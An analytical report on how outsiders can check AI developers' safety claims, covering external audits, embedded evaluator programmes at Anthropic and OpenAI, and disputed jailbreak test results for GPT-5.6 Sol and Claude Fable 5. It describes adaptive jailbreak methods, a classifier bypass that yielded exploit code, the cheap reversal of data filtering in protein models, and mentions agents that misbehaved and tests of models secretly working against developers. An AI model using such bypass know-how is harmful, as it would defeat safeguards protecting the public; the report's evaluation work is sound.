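Under Illinois's SB 315, scheduled audits start in 2028, so the law will produce no findings for more than a year. How much outsiders learn from the audits will depend on whether auditors test controls in operation or mainly review documents, and on how much of the findings developers have to release. A published statement only that an audit took place would add little to a company's own description of its controls.

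A customer who receives an audit report needs to know who wrote it, and California's auditor registry could make the auditor easier to identify. But the registry would show the public only a list of auditors, not their findings, so it could at most make other evidence more credible.

Existing law can also force disclosure after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims to consumers, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court case can make internal documents public, but the process is slow and the documents usually cover only controls that have already failed.

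In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases to be made earlier, before training runs. This would partly answer Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases start from a finished model. It would also cover the period in which some of OpenAI's agents had misbehaved. The proposal would provide outside evidence only if someone other than the developer had to read the safety case and could reject it.

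### Evaluators inside the companies

In the United States, most recent progress has come through voluntary agreements. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six large technology companies agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could arguably meet that wording with a conventional security audit that doesn't test any safeguards. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the commitment also leaves open who pays the evaluators, what access they get and to whom they report.

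Earlier that month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further, pledging to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun doing so (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms differ a great deal.

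| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with company hardware and internal systems |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow, for this one task |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
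| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | "Deep access", mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

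An auditor's right to publish matters as much as its access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted content, so readers will know that something is missing. Under its current arrangement, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If SecureBio published nothing about a chapter, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had found nothing worth reporting or hadn't received permission.

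OpenAI's programme drew immediate criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomed it because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

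Mowshowitz's view seems fair. The restrictions will matter most if Apollo finds no problem, because readers will then need to know what OpenAI withheld and which employees it kept out of the interviews. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* was published before its staff had any results and sets out the conditions they will work under, which will help readers judge how much the restrictions matter.

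Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the weeks before the programme began, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. If employees are afraid to speak, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the company's controls work.

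Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Companies also pay their ordinary auditors, but those auditors work under professional standards and can lose their licences. AI evaluators don't yet have equivalent standards or licensing.

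Even the broadest of these agreements leaves some descriptions unchecked. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, probably for good privacy reasons, so METR can't inspect stored conversations to check whether the company deletes them after 30 days. A conventional auditor could do that, and a Type II report on retention would be useful evidence for the customers entitled to read it.

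## Two models on which the sources disagree

Few customers will read an auditor's report on an AI model. Most will instead find several public statements about its safeguards, some of which seem to contradict each other, as happened with two models released in the summer of 2026. The contradiction over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mostly disappears once we compare what each tester did. More of it remains for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because so much of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

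### Three verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards in several rounds before the model's launch in July 2026, according to the safeguards chapter of OpenAI's system card. UK AISI reported the jailbreaks it had found, OpenAI improved the system, and UK AISI tried again. In every round up to the launch, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of them). The jailbreaks also did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking tests.

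FAR.AI tested the model a few days after OpenAI published the card and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI had already judged the safeguards good enough for release, knowing what UK AISI had found.

| | UK AISI | FAR.AI | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Grey-box: the safety reasoner's chain of thought, exact policy wording, live classifier labels | Ordinary API access | Its own internal evidence and the outside testers' findings |
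| Effort | Several rounds, often only hours per jailbreak | 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by one expert | Over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search, plus human testers |
| Kind of attack | Developed with feedback, including for long agent tasks | Fixed in advance, chat only | Automated and human, including agent tasks |
| Success criterion | A universal cyber jailbreak; threshold unpublished | Harmful answers to over 75 per cent of a domain's requests | Risk "sufficiently" minimised; threshold unpublished |
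| Configuration | Successive versions before launch | The public API, first screened at medium reasoning effort | The launch version |
| Date | Up to the launch | Week of 13 July 2026 | By 9 July 2026 |

The UK AISI column relies on OpenAI's summary. The UK AI Security Institute's index, which runs to 26 October, lists no post whose title describes a test of this model's safeguards. The main finding is as credible as OpenAI's report of the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but the summary omits the number of rounds, the number of people who took part and how long the slowest search took.

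### Why both testers can be right

The most important difference is the kind of attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* leaves out adaptive methods, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that UK AISI announced in February. OpenAI doesn't say whether the testers used it on GPT-5.6 Sol, but those testers could see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt, which would help with any method of this kind.

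Feedback can make a jailbreak much easier to find. Suppose, as an invented example, that a jailbreak requires five choices with ten options each, and only one of the 100,000 combinations works. Someone who tries 1,000 different combinations at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If each attempt also revealed which of the five choices were right, ten attempts would be enough. Real classifier labels reveal much less, but 1,500 fixed attacks could still fail against a system that an expert who learns from each attempt can break in an afternoon.

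OpenAI's repairs are another possible explanation. FAR.AI tested the system after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, so the public version may have been stronger than the versions UK AISI broke. But FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the older GPT-5.5, where UK AISI had needed six hours to find one, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI had updated that model's safeguards too, so the comparison isn't conclusive. FAR.AI's test produced a zero for every Claude and GPT model in its results. The test clearly separates these models from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the zeros are weak evidence of how long UK AISI's experts would need to break them.

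The testers may also have meant different things by "universal". In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies describes universal jailbreaks as a way to carry out harmful processes that need many exchanges with a model, and stresses that the information has to be accurate. FAR.AI counts separate requests within a domain and doesn't check whether the answers are accurate. An attack that worked on 70 per cent of FAR.AI's cyber requests would not have counted towards its total, although it might be very useful to a criminal.

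FAR.AI's grading errors probably matter less here. Its automated graders missed 11.4 per cent of real jailbreaks in cybersecurity, the lowest rate of any domain. If that rate held for every attack, one that worked on about 85 per cent of the requests would still have reached the threshold.

UK AISI's result also has limits, because the institute could read the safety reasoner's thoughts and OpenAI's exact policy wording. An ordinary attacker can't, so finding a jailbreak would probably take them much longer. But that access mainly helps with finding a jailbreak. If somebody published one that worked without special privileges, other people could use it too.

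### Whether OpenAI's decision follows

OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 Sol card that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. It is debatable whether a few hours of an expert's time meets that aim. OpenAI could reply that the experts had inside information, and that it could ban real attackers' accounts while they searched.

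OpenAI's case also depends on what a successful attacker could do. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. OpenAI argues that groups planning a catastrophic attack lack skills, money and equipment that the model doesn't necessarily provide. It also thinks the model is currently better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, so broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

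These arguments are weaker for another danger in OpenAI's threat model, in which moderately skilled people with few resources attack large numbers of poorly protected systems. These attackers would need less help from the model, and they could use a jailbreak someone else had shared instead of finding their own. UK AISI's jailbreaks for long agent tasks are especially relevant because OpenAI says serious help with cyberattacks takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges.

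OpenAI says that it mitigated all findings from the four private red-teaming companies before launch. It says that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" UK AISI's jailbreaks, but doesn't say whether it succeeded with every one. It adds that UK AISI expects more red-teaming to turn up similar jailbreaks. Each round after the first partly tested the previous repairs, and the testers still got past the safeguards every time.

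All three verdicts can therefore be true if we read them narrowly. Experts with inside information could break successive versions before launch, a large set of fixed attacks couldn't break the public version, and OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable. UK AISI's and FAR.AI's results don't prove or refute OpenAI's judgement, because neither measures how much harm a jailbroken model would cause. FAR.AI's result is somewhat reassuring for a customer worried about people copying jailbreaks from the internet, but UK AISI's is the better guide to what a skilled and patient attacker could achieve. The most useful missing test would be to give UK AISI's experts ordinary accounts on the public product and record how long they take to break its safeguards.

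### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models have the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, and gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. It said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Fable 5's classifiers are therefore meant to stop the public from using capabilities that the underlying model has.

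Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days later, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, and said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks.

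If "thousands" means at least 2,000 hours, the claim is a strong one. In the simple model applied earlier to UK AISI's seven-hour search, every hour of work has the same chance of success. If a search of *T* hours finds nothing, the 95 per cent lower bound on the average search time μ is given by

e^(−*T*/μ) = 0.05, so μ ≈ *T*/3

With 2,000 hours, the average would be at least about 670 hours. The true bound is lower, because testers tend to try the same ideas and some may not have been looking for universal jailbreaks. But even if only a tenth of the hours counted, the average would be at least 67 hours, far more than UK AISI often needed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

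That comparison would favour Fable 5 only if the testers had similar skill and access. In its statement, Anthropic gives the total but doesn't divide it among the testers or describe their access. UK AISI's index lists no post by the institute on the safeguards of either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The company and its critics therefore already disagreed about what should count as a jailbreak before the next claim, which had much greater consequences.

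### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities.

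The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time.

The parties disclosed very different amounts of information. An Amazon spokesman quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that the company doesn't share details of those discussions. His statement neither confirms nor disputes Anthropic's description of the report.

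An administration official quoted in the same article said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of the controls. Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. CyberScoop also reports that Amazon's findings had alarmed the administration, and that Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached an agreement on new safeguards. The "significant progress" Lutnick described in a letter of 26 June referred to the negotiations, not to test results.

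Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, was the only outside expert to comment in detail. She had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic gave her. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her as saying the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she found the bypass easy to carry out but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Her opinion is useful evidence from someone outside the dispute, though Anthropic chose who would see the report.

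Anthropic is also the source for CAISI's favourable opinion. The company writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". It doesn't cite a CAISI report, so readers can't see how long the tests took, what the researchers tried or what reservations they had. The Miami Herald then reported that CAISI had "independently tested and approved the new safeguards". Anthropic hadn't mentioned approval, and the newspaper's readers could easily think that CAISI had issued a certificate.

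The end of the controls doesn't show that the government found the safeguards strong either. It may have found them strong, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Officials might have lifted the controls because of these promises, the new classifier, the weakness of their original case, or some combination.

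### What the bypass produced

Anthropic's description of the bypass changed. On 12 June, it described a small number of minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said in the earlier statement that the government had provided only verbal evidence, so Anthropic may not have had the full report at that point.

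The addition matters because Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A "minor" jailbreak reaches only Anthropic's safety margin of probably harmless requests, a "narrow harmful" one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. On 30 June, Anthropic classified all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor.

For most of the Amazon findings, that seems reasonable, since people find vulnerabilities to fix them. The exploit code is harder to explain that way, because Anthropic's detailed list of blocked uses, published after the redeployment, classifies exploit development as a high-risk activity, and the company says it blocks automatic generation of exploits. Defenders write short demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real, and a demonstration isn't necessarily a usable weapon. But the classifiers let through something that at least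 resembles what Anthropic meant them to stop.

An unnamed Anthropic source told Axios that company officials had argued to the administration that the bypass didn't show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. This argument is hard to reconcile with the exploit code, unless "flaw" means only a failure that leads to harm. Readers also couldn't have checked it in June, because Anthropic hadn't yet published the detailed list.

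### The argument from weaker models

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. It reports that many weaker models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could also find the vulnerabilities Amazon found. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If this is right, it is a good argument about the risk that Fable 5 added, which is what matters in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. An attacker who could get the same vulnerabilities from another model gains nothing by using Fable 5, so the added risk from them is roughly zero.

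How close to zero it is depends on how reliably the other models succeed, and Anthropic reports only that they *could* do it. Suppose Fable 5 finds a given vulnerability in 90 per cent of attempts and a weaker model finds it in 10 per cent. Both can find it, but the weaker model needs 22 attempts to have the same chance of success that Fable 5 has in one. If it also produces dozens of false alarms, the attacker needs the expertise to sort through them. This probably matters little for simple flaws, but Anthropic could have removed the doubt by publishing success rates.

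The argument is much less informative about the safeguard. If someone gets past a safeguard, it has failed even if what they obtain is harmless, and it then matters whether the same safeguard was also protecting something dangerous. Amazon's researchers could find only the vulnerabilities in the code they tested, and those happened to be ones that weaker models could find too. Their result doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done with code containing a vulnerability that only Mythos 5 could find.

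There is some reason to worry about that case, because Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help with easy vulnerabilities but not with very difficult ones, and a request to repair code looks the same either way. The classifiers would have to judge the difficulty of the vulnerability from the code or from the model's work on it. They may be able to, since they also examine outputs. A direct test would apply Amazon's technique to code with vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, and compare all three models. Anthropic doesn't report such a test in its post on the redeployment. Its statement that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" therefore describes what Amazon obtained, not necessarily the most that anyone could have obtained.

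When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so if Amazon's researchers repeated their work, they might still get the same information from that model. The new classifier reduces risk mainly if the technique could have reached something beyond Opus 4.8's abilities, a possibility that Anthropic's argument leaves open. If it couldn't have, the classifier may have done more to satisfy the government than to stop attackers.

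The "over 99 per cent" figure also doesn't establish how strong the new safeguard is, because it covers the specific technique in Amazon's report, and a classifier trained to recognise one technique may do worse on variations of it. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested. If one attempt in a hundred got through at random, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, though Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no figure for this.

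FAR.AI's clean result for Fable 5 dates from the week of 13 July, after these changes, so it can't show whether the June version would have done as well. FAR.AI was also looking for universal jailbreaks, which nobody claims Amazon had found.

Judging by the public evidence, the suspension was out of proportion to the harm Amazon's findings could have caused. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop companies from releasing new models, and it is hard to see how any current model could meet a standard of no narrow jailbreaks. But officials had learned that a simple request could get past the safeguards on an exceptionally capable model within days of its launch, and they may not have known how much further the technique could go. They may also have had unpublished evidence.

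### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

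Assessors score a jailbreak on the same four measures as in the Frontier Model Forum's later draft, and the scores add up to a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the provisional level, for example if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it. The Amazon finding might score as follows.

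| Measure | What it asks | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | Probably above zero, since it worked for several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Once attackers know the technique, how much work and skill do they need to use it? | Probably high, since the request was simple |
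| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get hold of the technique? | High, since it was easy and the press described it |

On Anthropic's evidence, the finding is CJS-0, and the other three rows don't count. The result is very sensitive to the top row, capability gain. The Forum scores each row from zero to three, so a jailbreak that scored one for capability gain, one for breadth and three for each of the other two rows would total eight out of twelve. If an assessor decided that Fable 5 found the vulnerabilities slightly more reliably than other models did, the finding could move from CJS-0 to fairly serious.

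Anthropic illustrates its rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it at that time would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The level is a reasonable measure of present danger, but not of how well the safeguard works, since the safeguard failed in the same way both times.

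Measuring against existing tools can also understate the harm of jailbreaks when several companies' models are jailbroken. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month and someone jailbreaks both. If each jailbroken model counts as a tool that attackers already have, both jailbreaks score zero, although together they have given attackers something new. Every company could then use its competitors' jailbreaks to excuse its own, even though FAR.AI warns that attackers refused by one model can look for another that will help. The baseline should therefore include only what other models provide without a jailbreak. Anthropic says that other models found Amazon's vulnerabilities without one, so its argument would still hold under this baseline.

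The way the scores combine is easier to defend. Adding them makes sense if each score is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(*G* × *B* × *E* × *D*) = log *G* + log *B* + log *E* + log *D*

Here *G*, *B*, *E* and *D* stand for the four measures in the table. A jailbreak that is ten times as useful as another but ten times as hard to obtain would then score about the same. The weakness is that *D*, discoverability, can change suddenly. A powerful universal jailbreak that only a trusted researcher knows scores zero on this measure until somebody leaks it. Assessors could give such a jailbreak a second score, as if it were already public, so that the developer knows how urgently to fix it.

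Anthropic also has an interest in how the scale is designed. The draft rates a finding CJS-0 if weaker models can match it, and Anthropic had used the same reasoning in its own defence on 12 June. The rule may still be sound, and Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, is one of the partners working on the scale. But a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to choose a baseline that favours it, and the draft doesn't require anyone else to check the score.

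If the two sides had had such a scale in June, they might still have disagreed, but about a question that a third party could test. The third party could have given the same code to several models and counted how often each found the vulnerabilities. It would have needed Amazon's report and the code, and its findings would have been more convincing if neither Anthropic nor the government had chosen it.

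## How long a published result stays valid

Most results about safeguards lose value as developers update their products, sometimes within weeks. Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier for Claude Fable 5 after the product alarmed the US government in June, so anyone who repeated Amazon's work in August would have been attacking a different product. Amazon's result is still true of Fable 5 as it was in June, but it is much weaker evidence about what customers use now.

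### What can change after a test

The most visible change is a new model version, which may be safer in one respect and no safer in others. FAR.AI ran its attacks on Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and on Grok 4.5 two weeks later. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that ten of the expert's attacks were universal biology jailbreaks against the older version, and none were against the newer one. If the two versions were equally easy to attack, all ten differences would favour the same version only about once in 500 times (2 × 0.5¹⁰), so the improvement is probably real. But the ten attacks may have shared one idea, and a single fix could then have stopped them all. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks, and random search found more of them overall.

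A developer can also change a safeguard without changing the model or its name. On 7 August, Anthropic made Fable 5's biology classifier much narrower so that it would block fewer harmless questions (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Developers can also make such changes between a test and the launch, as with GPT-5.5, whose final configuration UK AISI couldn't verify.

A published result also doesn't cover access routes added after the test. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. A test of the public product doesn't show what a verified user could get from these models, or what a criminal could get by taking over a verified user's account.

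Attackers can make a result out of date even if the developer changes nothing. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that succeeded against the best-defended systems. A system's record of resisting earlier attacks does not limit how well a new one will work. FAR.AI's failed random attacks support an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the success rate, but only for attacks built from its 67 components. An attack from outside that set could succeed every time without contradicting any of FAR.AI's results.

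Attackers can also get better or cheaper tools without inventing anything. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that language models help people remove safeguards from open-weight biology models. If a test was designed on the assumption that attackers lack machine-learning skills, its result could therefore come to overstate how well the safeguard works.

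Better open-weight models also reduce what a safeguard on a closed model can achieve. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap also applied to Fable 5, open-weight models would match its underlying cyber capabilities between October 2026 and January 2027. After that, attackers could use an open-weight model instead, even if Fable 5's classifiers still worked perfectly.

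### Claude Fable 5 from June to September

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" but stricter than ideal, and said it would refine them. The table shows the main changes over the following 12 weeks and the published tests of each configuration.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Published tests of that configuration |
|---|---|---|
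| 9 June | Launch, with almost all biology requests blocked and Claude Opus 4.8 answering instead | Attacks before launch, including a bug bounty; Amazon's bypass; CAISI's test of the original safeguards |
| 10 June | Anthropic promises to make its hidden limits on AI development visible | The tests above still apply, because they concerned other safeguards |
| 1 July | Return after the June suspension, with a new cyber classifier | Anthropic's test of the Amazon technique; CAISI's test of the new safeguards; FAR.AI's attacks in the week of 13 July |
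| 7 August | A narrower biology classifier, with Claude Opus 5 now answering blocked biology requests | Anthropic's own count of how often the classifier intervened |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, a new model version with changed classifiers | Anthropic's system card |

FAR.AI therefore tested a combination of the July cyber classifier and the original biology classifier. It found no universal biology jailbreaks, but that result is less impressive because the biology classifier was blocking almost everything to do with biology. A filter that broad can stop a harmful request without distinguishing it from a harmless one.

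In Anthropic's tests, the August revision of the classifier reduced biology-related interventions by about 85 per cent. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could be used for harm. Its announcement doesn't include how often the classifier triggered in those cases, or any results from attacks on the new version.

The new classifier may stop dangerous requests just as well, since Anthropic rewrote its rules with advice from experts and trained it on new data. But attackers now have more permitted topics in which to hide a request, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. FAR.AI's biology result was current for the public product for less than four weeks, and somebody would have to repeat the attacks to find out whether it still holds.

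The fallback model for blocked biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August. A tester who measured how much help a blocked user could still get would therefore have to repeat the measurement even if the classifier had stayed the same.

Anthropic changed its classifiers and its data options with Fable 5.1. TechSpot reports that the new classifiers produce fewer false positives, according to Anthropic, and that customers get more control over data and logging while the safety controls stay active. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* describes an option for business customers under which Anthropic retains none of their data. Anthropic had said it needed its earlier 30-day retention rule to study jailbreaks, so evidence about how well it detected misuse under that rule may not apply to customers who use this option.

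Anthropic also relaxed the rules on looking for vulnerabilities in source code. Some of the answers that Amazon's researchers got in June by bypassing a safeguard may therefore have been permitted in September. If so, repeating their test could produce the same answers without counting as a bypass.

### Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a model's full name may not identify which version somebody tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports that new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna went into ChatGPT on 6 August, while the July versions stayed in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Customers then had access to two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time.

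UK AISI attacked successive versions before the July launch, and FAR.AI tested the July model in the week after OpenAI published its card. Neither result covers the August model. OpenAI gives refusal scores for both the July and August models, but it measured them without the monitors.

| Refusal test (higher is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe requests | 0.943 | 0.954 |
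| Biology, dual-use requests | 0.911 | 0.945 |
| Cyber, requests from real use | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| Cyber, synthetic requests | 0.998 | 0.982 |

Three scores rose and one fell. OpenAI considers the biology results comparable to July's and gives no margins of error, so some of these changes may be noise. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new Sol scored significantly lower than the ChatGPT model it replaced (0.901 against 0.967). OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tested the new model with users, and said it would investigate the difference.

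For other evidence, OpenAI relied on the July release. The August models have the same safeguards, and their card refers readers to the July card for the monitors' performance. OpenAI also skipped its tests of whether the models could speed up AI research, because the new Sol had shown similar capabilities to the July version on other tests.

Reusing results this way saves work and is reasonable when the two models are similar enough. OpenAI tested how well the August models resist jailbreaks without the production safeguards, and found them comparable to recent predecessors. That test did not measure how well the monitors work with the new models.

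### Dating a claim

SecurityWeek described an "external bug bounty program spanning over 1,000 hours that yielded no universal jailbreaks" in its report on the launch of Fable 5. A customer who found this sentence in October might think it described the product then on sale.

To work out what date the claim applies to, the customer first has to find out what the participants attacked. The bounty ended before the launch on 9 June, so they attacked the spring version of Anthropic's classifiers. The company may have adjusted them again before release. By October, Anthropic had added a cyber classifier, narrowed the biology classifier, changed the fallback for biology and released Fable 5.1 with further changes.

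These changes don't all weaken the claim. The July cyber classifier blocks more than its predecessor, so it probably made jailbreaks harder to find, although nobody repeated the bounty to check. The August biology classifier blocks much less, so the bounty provides little evidence about it. An accurate version of the sentence would be: *in a bug bounty held before Claude Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, outside participants spent over 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards of the time and, according to Anthropic, found no universal jailbreak.*

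This version will stay true whatever Anthropic changes. The customer can add that Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 on 30 June, and that FAR.AI found none with its fixed attacks in mid-July. But the customer can't conclude that Fable 5.1 has no universal jailbreak. At most, the bounty suggests that Anthropic can build classifiers that withstand a fair amount of outside effort. That is a reason to expect later classifiers to be good, but it doesn't replace testing them.

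### Models that nobody can repair

A published result about an open-weight model is easier to date, because the original weights never change. Anyone can rerun the test on the same file years later. But people can also keep using that file. The University of Oxford (2025) points out that nobody can recall an openly available model after its release. A later repair doesn't change the copies people already have.

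One response is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that text models trained without dual-use biology material resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, said filtering could be more than ten times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training.

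In October 2026, researchers from the institute and elsewhere reported much less durable results for protein models, which learn from protein sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They trained some models on all the available proteins and others on a set without viral proteins.

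The filter worked selectively. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. The unfiltered models' predictions for viral proteins improved considerably from the smallest model to the largest, but the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 60). For non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family, the retroviruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families.

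Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the sequences they had removed, and the lost abilities returned almost completely. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. By the same conversion, the equivalent recovery would cost about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and about $1 for one with 150 million. The cost rises with size, so filtering might protect much larger models better, but these experiments don't show by how much.

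The same paper includes an estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The earlier experiment was not wrong, and 10,000 steps is far more than most safeguards added after training can withstand. But an attacker cares about how much money, skill and data an attack takes, and a safeguard can be ten times as durable as the alternatives and still be cheap to remove. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, with a budget of up to $30,000, could pay for the largest protein model's recovery about 380 times.

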